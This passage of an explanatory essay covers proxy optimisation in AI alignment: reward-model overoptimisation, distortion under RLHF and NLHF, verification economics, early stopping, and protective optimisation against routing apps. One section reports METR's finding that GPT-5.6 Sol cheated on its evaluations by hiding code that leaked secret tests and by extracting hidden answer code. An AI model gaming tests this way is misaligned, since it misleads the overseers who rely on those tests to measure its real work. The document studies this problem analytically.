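Optimising harder sometimes helped in these experiments. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. In these short runs, a strong penalty reduced the gold rating more than the judge's errors did.

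The gold rating is open to doubt. In the pair where both the judges and the language models had 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the judge that answered at once led by 135 points, so it should win about 69 per cent of comparisons. When Raychev and colleagues asked another, larger judge to compare the same two models, the higher-rated model won only 17 of 40. Over two such pairs it won 42 of 80, which is inconclusive. It also began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot penalise such repetition, but a reader who asks for several stories would notice it.

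### Comparisons hide how much people care

A reward model gives each response one score for everybody, even if users want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can lose when a developer has unlimited comparisons. They defined *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility under the trained language model, so a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations.

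In their model, each person assigns every response x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. If someone picks the worst possible response over the best only 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a medicine with either a detailed warning or a short reply. The warning matters greatly to the 30 per cent of users who have a certain illness, while the rest mildly prefer the short reply.

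| Group | Share of users | Value of warning | Value of short reply | Chance of choosing the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the illness | 30% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Other users | 70% | 0 | 0.2 | 28.5% |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.14 | 49.7% |

The short reply wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward, and a language model that maximises the reward always gives it. The welfare gap is 0.16 and the distortion is 0.30/0.14, or 2.14. The users with the illness have five times as much at stake as the other users, but their choice probabilities are only 2.3 times as far from 50 per cent, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

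More users would not help if each still gave only one comparison. The same 49.7 per cent would result if everyone were nearly indifferent and valued the short reply 0.003 more than the warning, in which case the short reply would be best. The developer could distinguish the two populations by asking the same people repeatedly. If their preferences differed, some would choose the warning almost every time.

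Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this minimum without fitting scores. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. The table compares NLHF with RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this model. The numbers for β = 4.6 are calculated from the paper's formulas.

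| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the starting model | The same at β = 4.6 | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most D² | 3.1 to 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| NLHF | D, or about β/2 for large β | 2.34 | D |

With only two responses, NLHF also picks the one that wins more comparisons, which here is the short reply. It has an advantage when there are three or more responses, especially if the language model must stay close to its starting point.

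For example, suppose 96 per cent of users value a worked solution at 1, a plain answer at 0.2 and a joke at 0, while the other 4 per cent value only the joke, at 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between a worked solution and one of the other two responses. The joke wins 4.9 per cent of its comparisons and the plain answer 4.4 per cent, so the joke gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never writes a worked solution, the trained model can produce only jokes or plain answers, and RLHF makes it tell jokes. A joke is worth 0.04 on average and a plain answer 0.19, so the distortion is 4.8.

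If developers asked users to choose between the joke and the plain answer, 69 per cent would choose the plain answer. NLHF gives each pair equal weight however often it occurs in the data, so it would choose correctly here. Gölz and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially. They also showed that the distortion has no upper limit for some distributions in which the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. They did not determine how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses are sampled from the starting model, a condition that would rule out the mismatch in this example.

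Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena give each language model a single score, fitted to votes from many kinds of users. Gölz and colleagues pointed out that the top-ranked model may therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where the zero of utility is set. Adding 1 to every utility in the medicine example would reduce the distortion from 2.14 to 1.14 but leave the welfare gap at 0.16. Gölz and colleagues' bounds therefore require a scale on which 0 means no benefit. They also assume that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone.

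### Distortion measured on coffee drinkers

The bounds describe populations constructed to make a method perform badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on real ratings. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured welfare with the ratings of people left out of training. Each method produced a lottery, a set of probabilities for serving each coffee, which had to stay fairly close to serving at random.

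The paper's method, GLHF, uses what an online service may know about a person, such as age or expertise, and can give different groups different lotteries. It guarantees that, with enough data, the distortion is at most D for every group in a list chosen beforehand, even if the groups overlap. Each group's benchmark is the single permitted lottery that is best for that group. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group in the coffee study and in a second study. In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to a science question while playing different characters.

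| Method | Coffee | Answers to a question |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF, with lotteries that vary by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF, with one lottery for everybody | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Serving at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With NLHF, the worst-off group of coffee drinkers got about 78 per cent of the benefit that the best lottery for that group would have given. That group did better under random serving than under NLHF, even though NLHF raised the average for the whole population. Training can therefore raise the average while leaving some groups worse off than before.

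These numbers are far below the theoretical worst case. When Brodkey and colleagues made the simulated choices noisy, with β = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09, compared with a worst case of D = 2.07. But the four coffees were an easy test, because people enjoyed most of them enough that even a random choice lost little, and the limit on the lotteries kept every method from making an extreme mistake. Random choice did much worse in the second study because two of the six answers were factually wrong. A language model can give many more responses than these, including some that are useless or dangerous, so its distortion could be much higher.

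### Tests that a model can cheat

For programming, developers can use automatic tests instead of people's opinions, but a model may find a way to pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work.

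METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

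| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate substantially. METR also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions.

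The highest estimate of the model's time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest. The gap is in measured performance rather than welfare, because a longer time horizon doesn't in itself save anyone time, and the test tasks had no users who would suffer from a false result. Neither estimate shows what the model could have done honestly. The lowest counts every cheat as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks properly, and the highest counts every cheat as a success, although the model didn't do the work.

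*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write software, separates the two scores more cleanly. It measures each finished piece of software by its pass rate on a set of validation tests, which serves as the proxy, and its pass rate on a set of tests that the coding program never sees, which serves as the true objective. Software that meets its specification should pass both sets, and *SpecBench* uses the two rates to define a "reward hacking gap".

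Suppose a piece of software passes 95 per cent of the validation tests and 60 per cent of the hidden ones. The proxy then overstates the result by 35 points, just as the routing company overstates the town's benefit by 10 units at five hundred cars an hour. To find the welfare gap, an analyst must also know how good the software could have been if the coding program had written it to meet the specification. If the best such software would have passed 70 per cent of the hidden tests, the loss by that measure is 10 points. If it would have passed only 60 per cent, there is no loss by that measure, although a customer who trusted the 95 per cent would still be misled.

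### What each measurement takes as the truth

The experiments of Gao, Aouad and Raychev and their colleagues use a larger reward model, the gold model, as the ground truth and measure the loss when a smaller model, the proxy, imitates it imperfectly. They can track this loss throughout training, which would be too expensive if people had to judge the outputs. But anything the gold model gets wrong counts as correct. If it rewards a confident tone over accuracy and the proxy learns to do the same, the measured loss from that error is zero.

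Distortion measures the loss, judged by users' own utilities, that remains after the reward model has learned everything it can from the comparisons. More data and larger reward models reduce the loss in the gold-model experiments but cannot remove the loss in the medicine example. Both losses can occur in a deployed chatbot, but researchers have measured them in different units and on different tasks, so the figures cannot be added together.

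Hidden tests are the easiest of these standards to check, because anyone can rerun the software and get the same result. They are also the narrowest, since they cover only the behaviour their authors thought to test. If the routing company's specification left out the residents, new routing software could pass every hidden test and still send five hundred cars an hour through the town.

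## Reducing the loss

The designer of a system can correct the specified benefit, revise it while the system runs, or stop the optimisation early. Owners can pay to check the system's work, and the people it affects can change the conditions it responds to. A government can also charge for the harm, as Pigou proposed. All of these methods require some knowledge of the true benefit, and any of them can increase the loss.

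### Correcting the costliest error first

A designer who knows of several errors in a formula may be able to correct only one, and the largest is not always the best choice. Parameters are *separable* when changing one does not affect the slope of the benefit for another. When they are separable, each gradient error causes its own loss, equal to the square of the error divided by twice the curvature, and the designer can rank the errors by these losses.

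Suppose the routing company sends cars down Elm Street and Oak Street, which are on opposite sides of a town and share no junction. The company has left the residents of both streets out of its social-utility function.

| Street | Gradient error (harm missing per hundred cars) | Size of curvature | Extra cars an hour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 1 | 0.2 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Oak | 2 | 2 | 100 | 1 |

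The company should start with Elm Street, although its error there is half as large as on Oak Street. Cars on Elm Street hardly slow one another down, so the drivers' gain per car falls slowly as cars are added, and a small error sends many extra cars there. Halving the error for Elm Street would save 1.875 units, more than removing the error for Oak Street entirely.

The ranking can change once the company counts the cost of finding the right figures. If surveying Elm Street costs 2 units and surveying Oak Street costs 0.3, the net gains are 0.5 and 0.7, so a company that can pay for only one survey should choose Oak Street.

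The company can rank its errors without knowing them in advance. It can change the traffic on each street slightly, measure the effect on drivers and residents, and calculate each street's loss from the slope and curvature of the true benefit. The influence function of Kulynych and colleagues gives the same ranking when the formula has the right curvature, because each street's share of the influence function is then twice that street's loss.

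When parameters interact, correcting one error completely can be worse than correcting it partly. On Ash Street and Birch Street, which meet at a junction, leaving out both groups of residents creates a gap of 3. Correcting half of the error for Ash reduces the gap to 2.25, but correcting all of it returns the gap to 3, because the company now sends too many cars down Birch. Halving both errors reduces the gap to 0.75. The designer therefore has to compare whole sets of corrections, using the full table of second derivatives.

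Errors in a language model's learned reward also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies them by their effect on *policy-gradient* training, which makes responses more likely when they score above the model's current average. Suppose the model's responses score 0.2 on average at the start, the best response scores 1, and a bad response is worth 0.

- If the bad response scores 1.1, it beats the best one, and maximising the reward leads to the bad response.
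- If it scores 0.5, the best response still has the highest score, but training may stall near the bad one. The bad response beats the average at first, so the model begins to give it more often.
- If it scores 0.1, it is below the average, and the error does neither kind of harm.

A developer who checks only which response has the highest score would miss the error in the second case. Training might eventually reach the best response, but the true reward would rise more slowly.

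Correcting the formula reduces the loss most reliably when the provider maximises only the specified benefit. If the provider also pursues its own interests, a formula that exaggerates the harm can offset that self-interest, so correcting it could increase the loss.

### Revising the formula while the system runs

A designer can also release a system with an incomplete formula and revise the formula as results come in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising a fixed proxy can drive the attributes it omits to their minimum values, studied this remedy and a second one, limiting the system's impact. They assumed that the true benefit is concave, the resource limit is convex and both are smooth. They also kept the compactness condition under which a fixed proxy can cause an unlimited loss.

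An impact limit requires the robot to leave every attribute that the proxy omits at its starting value. The proxy equals the true benefit when those attributes are at their starting values, so any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in the true benefit. The robot can no longer gain revenue by reducing diversity.

The limit can also prevent nearly all improvement. In the content-ranking example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, and these levels use up all the resources. If the proxy covers revenue and engagement and the other two must stay at 7, the system stays where it began, with a true benefit of 16 instead of 20. A routing company that had to keep an empty street as quiet as before could send no cars down it, and would forgo all 16 units.

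Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledged that designers would find it difficult in practice to make the robot preserve many attributes that they have not listed and may not know. Early research approximates this by penalising changes to the overall state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected a robust version to remain hard to build.

Interactive updating lets the robot change the omitted attributes, but a person reviews the results at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These reviews alone don't guarantee a gain, because between them the robot could raise a listed attribute by a tiny amount while lowering an omitted one enormously. If the person must prepare for the worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off at once, which gains nothing.

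Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assumed that the robot is *efficient*. It may lower diversity to gain revenue, but it wastes nothing. More exactly, no other feasible state achieves at least the same proxy score with smaller changes to some attributes and no larger changes to the rest.

The person also has to choose the right proxy. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the benefit people gain from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed for the increase. In the content-ranking example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s, so scarce attributes are the most sensitive. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

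By their Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises the true benefit. Such a change moves resources from attributes where they do less good to ones where they do more. The guarantee holds only in a neighbourhood of the current state, because sensitivities change as the robot works. The robot must therefore move slowly enough to stay in that neighbourhood until the next review.

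In the example, a proxy based on revenue and engagement is right until all four values reach 5. Beyond that point, revenue and engagement are less sensitive than the omitted attributes, and the designer must stop optimising or change the proxy.

Updating can also stop short of the ideal. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.2. Those three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so a two-attribute proxy cannot include them all, and the guarantee no longer applies. The true benefit is then about 19.2, which is 0.8 below the ideal.

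Combining the two remedies removes this obstacle. At each review, the designer builds the proxy from the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the system then converges to the ideal. The table applies this method to the content-ranking example, with two attributes in the proxy at a time.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True benefit |
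|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After optimising revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After optimising engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Here, two reviews are enough even though no proxy covers more than half of what people value. Combining the remedies requires the assumptions behind both, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell noted that each is hard to satisfy in practice. The robot must also not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

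The model also makes the designer's task easier by assuming that the person knows the true benefit but cannot convey all of it to the robot at once. A routing company that has never thought about the residents could review the traffic every month, look only at its drivers' journey times, and find no reason to change anything. Interactive updating helps such a company only if the reviews include information from people its formula leaves out.

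### Stopping early

A designer who cannot improve the formula can still choose how far to optimise it. In the town with one street, a company that starts with no cars and adds them gradually passes the ideal of four hundred an hour on its way to five hundred. Stopping between three hundred and five hundred is better than continuing to five hundred, but stopping before three hundred is worse.

If the company starts at seven hundred cars an hour, with the same formula and the same error, the advice reverses. The company now removes cars, and the true benefit rises from 7 at seven hundred to 12 at six hundred and 15 at five hundred. Because the benefit rises all the way, stopping early only loses some of it.

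With several parameters, the path may never reach the ideal. Suppose the company's formula leaves out the residents of Ash Street and counts the harm on Birch Street twice. If the company starts with empty streets and always moves in the direction that raises its formula fastest, it ends with seven hundred cars an hour on Ash and one hundred on Birch, where the gap is 9. The best point on this path is five hundred on Ash and two hundred on Birch, where the gap is 3, so stopping there removes two thirds of the loss.

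Early stopping helps so much here because errors in flat directions take the longest to have their full effect. The company gets the total traffic nearly right before it moves far towards the wrong split between the streets.

There is evidence for the same pattern in *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often lowers the true reward. This point is hard to recognise without seeing the true reward.

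A limit on the gradient error gives a cautious rule. If the company knows that its slope is wrong by at most 3 units per hundred cars, it can keep adding cars while the specified slope exceeds 3, because the true slope is then still positive. Starting from zero, the company stops at 350 cars an hour, where the true benefit is 15.75. This is better than the result of optimising fully, even though the company overestimated the maximum error.

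The same rule also causes a large loss when the company starts from above, at 700. It stops at 650, where the true benefit is 9.75 instead of the 15 it could have reached. If the company also knew that it could only have overlooked a harm, it would continue, because removing cars would then do at least as much good as its formula shows. Knowing the direction of the error would therefore reduce the loss considerably, even if the company didn't know the error's size.

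Karwowski derived a stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and derived limits on how much reward the method gives up. The proof applies to *Markov decision processes*, standard models in which each action affects the situation the system faces next.

Karwowski also proposed training for the highest worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. Suppose the company in the town knows only that the residents' harm is between 0 and 4 units per hundred cars. The worst case is 4, so the company maximises 6θ − θ² by sending three hundred cars an hour, which guarantees a true benefit of at least 9. But if the harm is really 2, the gap is 1, the same as when the company ignored the residents. Training for the worst case protects society from a very bad result, but it may not reduce the loss in the case that occurs.

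Marklund and colleagues found that weak optimisation can help, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". It shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable degree of optimisation exist, so a designer would still have to find them.

### Paying for verification

The owner of a system can pay to check its work, for example with hidden tests for software. Pinter added this option to the model in which agents divert computing capacity to a proxy score. The owner chooses an amount of verification, s, which reduces the weight the agent gives to the proxy score from ψ to ψe^(−s). The cost of verification rises with the square of s.

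If every firm verifies more and keeps the same AI capacity, agents divert less capacity to the proxy task and firms produce more. This may not raise welfare, because higher production raises wages, which leads agents to move some capacity back to the proxy task. Each owner takes wages as given when deciding how much to spend on verification, and so expects diversion to fall more than it does when every firm verifies more.

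Verification also reduces the risk of an economy-wide loss, so more verification may raise or lower welfare, depending on whether this effect or the wage effect is larger. Without that risk, only the wage effect remains, and a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare.

Pinter found a clearer answer for firms that move money from AI capacity to verification. An owner who has already chosen the most profitable combination gets the same return from the last pound spent on each. A small shift between them therefore leaves total spending unchanged and, if the risk stayed the same, would leave useful production unchanged too, because better control would make up for the smaller capacity. All of the reduction in capacity would come out of diversion. Lower diversion then reduces the common risk, which raises welfare by giving agents a reason to do more useful work and by making losses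 less likely.

In Pinter's numerical example, firms install a capacity of about 1.196 and agents divert 0.443 of it. Raising s from about 0.81 to 0.91 would go with a cut of about 0.054 in capacity. If the initial rates of change held, diversion would fall to about 0.39, and welfare would rise by about as much as it would from a 0.37 per cent increase in consumption at the time of the investment.

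Adding verification without cutting capacity also helps in this example. Pinter's formulas give a gain of about 0.018 per unit of s, compared with 0.037 for the shift. The wage effect subtracts about 0.006, but the lower risk more than makes up for it, so the uncertain sign does not mean that extra verification does harm in every economy.

The result for the shift has its own conditions:

- Diversion must raise the common risk. Otherwise the shift neither helps nor harms, to a first approximation.
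- The feedback from risk to diversion must not be so strong that it outweighs the forces restraining diversion.
- Owners must start from a combination of capacity and verification that is privately optimal, with some of each and some diversion.

When these conditions hold, the result extends to an economy with two sectors. It applies even to a sector where more AI capacity by itself would raise welfare, such as the device makers in Pinter's earlier example. However, the result concerns a coordinated shift of spending, and a government subsidy for verification would generally cause a different change. For example, firms might buy more verification without cutting their AI capacity, and the effect on welfare would then be uncertain again.

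### Action by the people affected

All the methods so far require the designer or the owner to cooperate. Kulynych and colleagues proposed protective optimization technologies for people who cannot count on that cooperation. These people cannot change the system's objective, but they can change some of its inputs, such as the traffic conditions a routing app responds to. They know how the system harms them, and they understand their own welfare better than the provider does.

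The choice of inputs is a problem with two levels. Let x be the present inputs and x′ the altered ones. At the lower level, the system responds to the inputs it receives by choosing

θ* = arg max U(x′; θ).

At the upper level, the people affected look for an x′ that is cheap to bring about and leads to a good response:

make C(x → x′) small and B_pot(θ*) large.

C is the cost of changing the inputs, and B_pot is the benefit that the tool's users want to increase. They must work out how the system will respond before they can tell which change is best.

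Some people already do this. Uber drivers have made the pricing software raise fares by switching their apps off and on again together. AdNauseam, a browser tool, fills the advertising network with false information by clicking on every advertisement its user receives, but it has no noticeable effect unless many people use it. Other methods work for one person alone. For example, Jobscan helps applicants edit a résumé to get past automated screening.

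#### Keeping traffic out of Leonia

Kulynych and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of Leonia, the New Jersey town that closed its streets to through-traffic. They represented its roads as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, using public map data and estimated travel times. They did not know Waze's routing method, so they assumed the app sends cars through the town whenever this is faster than the highway.

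The town can slow traffic on a segment, for example with a lower speed limit, a stop sign or speed bumps. If it slows only the fastest route, the app will pick the next fastest. The program therefore looks for a set of segments to slow so that every route through the town takes at least as long as the highway. It chooses the set with the smallest total length, since changes to long roads are likely to affect the town more.

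Without changes, cars start coming through Leonia once the highway takes more than 4 minutes, which is an average speed of about 31 miles an hour. If the town can add up to 25 per cent to the time on each segment, the threshold rises to 5.1 minutes, or about 26 miles an hour. The threshold can't rise much further under that limit, since no route can become more than a quarter slower. Adding up to 75 per cent keeps cars out until the highway slows to 19 miles an hour.

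The researchers also simulated Lieusaint, a larger town in France. Drivers there start cutting through town when the highway takes 7 minutes, and slowing segments by up to 75 per cent raises this threshold to 12 minutes.

The changes also slow the residents' own trips. The researchers compared the average travel time between every pair of points in each town before and after the changes. It rose more when the plan was designed to keep drivers on the highway at lower traffic speeds. Residents of Lieusaint lost more time than those of Leonia. Some of the diverted cars would probably also go through other towns instead. Once highway traffic stops completely, the town is the faster route no matter how residents change their roads.

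The simulation counts success as 1 if no cars come through and 0 otherwise. This leaves out the drivers, just as the company left out the residents. The earlier routing example shows how much such an omission can matter. The table also excludes the effort residents put into acting and any delay to their own trips.

| Residents' action | Cars an hour | Drivers' gain | Residents' loss | True benefit |
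|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Slow the route, costing drivers 2 units per hundred cars | 400 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Make the route only appear that much slower to the app | 400 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Slow the route enough to keep all the cars out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing the route reduces traffic to the ideal number of cars but leaves society 7 units worse off. A charge of the same size would give the treasury the 8 units that drivers lose in delays. Keeping out all cars is even worse than slowing the route.

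If every hundred cars did 6 units of harm instead of 2, the true benefit without any action would be −5, and keeping the cars out would gain 5. Physical barriers like those in the Leonia simulation are therefore best suited to traffic that does more harm than good overall.

Deceiving the app closes the gap entirely in the third row, because it diverts cars without delaying anyone who still uses the street. Kulynych and colleagues cite research showing how simulated devices could create a traffic jam that exists only in Waze's data. But residents who cared only about their own street would go on simulating traffic until the app sent no cars, instead of stopping at four hundred, and the true benefit would fall to zero.

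#### Credit scoring and the charge of gaming

In a second simulation, Kulynych and colleagues had a group of people take out and repay selected loans to change how a bank's software scored poorer applicants. Ten such loans reduced wrongful refusals among those applicants by nine, but the bank also approved more applicants who would not repay.

Providers may object that these methods game the system. The bank's software relies on accurate data about who repays, and Waze relies on accurate data about traffic. Manipulating the data may harm other people who depend on it, and people with no grievance can use the same methods.

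Kulynych and colleagues replied that they are concerned with cases of social justice, in which the people who manipulate the system are those least able to cope with its effects and have few other ways to contest it. They added that the tools can expose a hidden harm. For example, if a company changes its software to defeat the residents' efforts, it shows publicly that it intends the traffic to continue.

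This reply is a good defence of people in Leonia's position, but it does not show that their action benefits society. A wealthy suburb could use the same program to push cars into a poorer one. Kulynych and colleagues recognised that if several groups respond to one another's tools, those with the most knowledge and money are likely to have the most effective ones, and the people who most need protection may have none. They called for tools that give weaker groups a way to respond. They also warned that a provider that tracks people through many channels is much harder to influence, because changing one input leaves the others intact.
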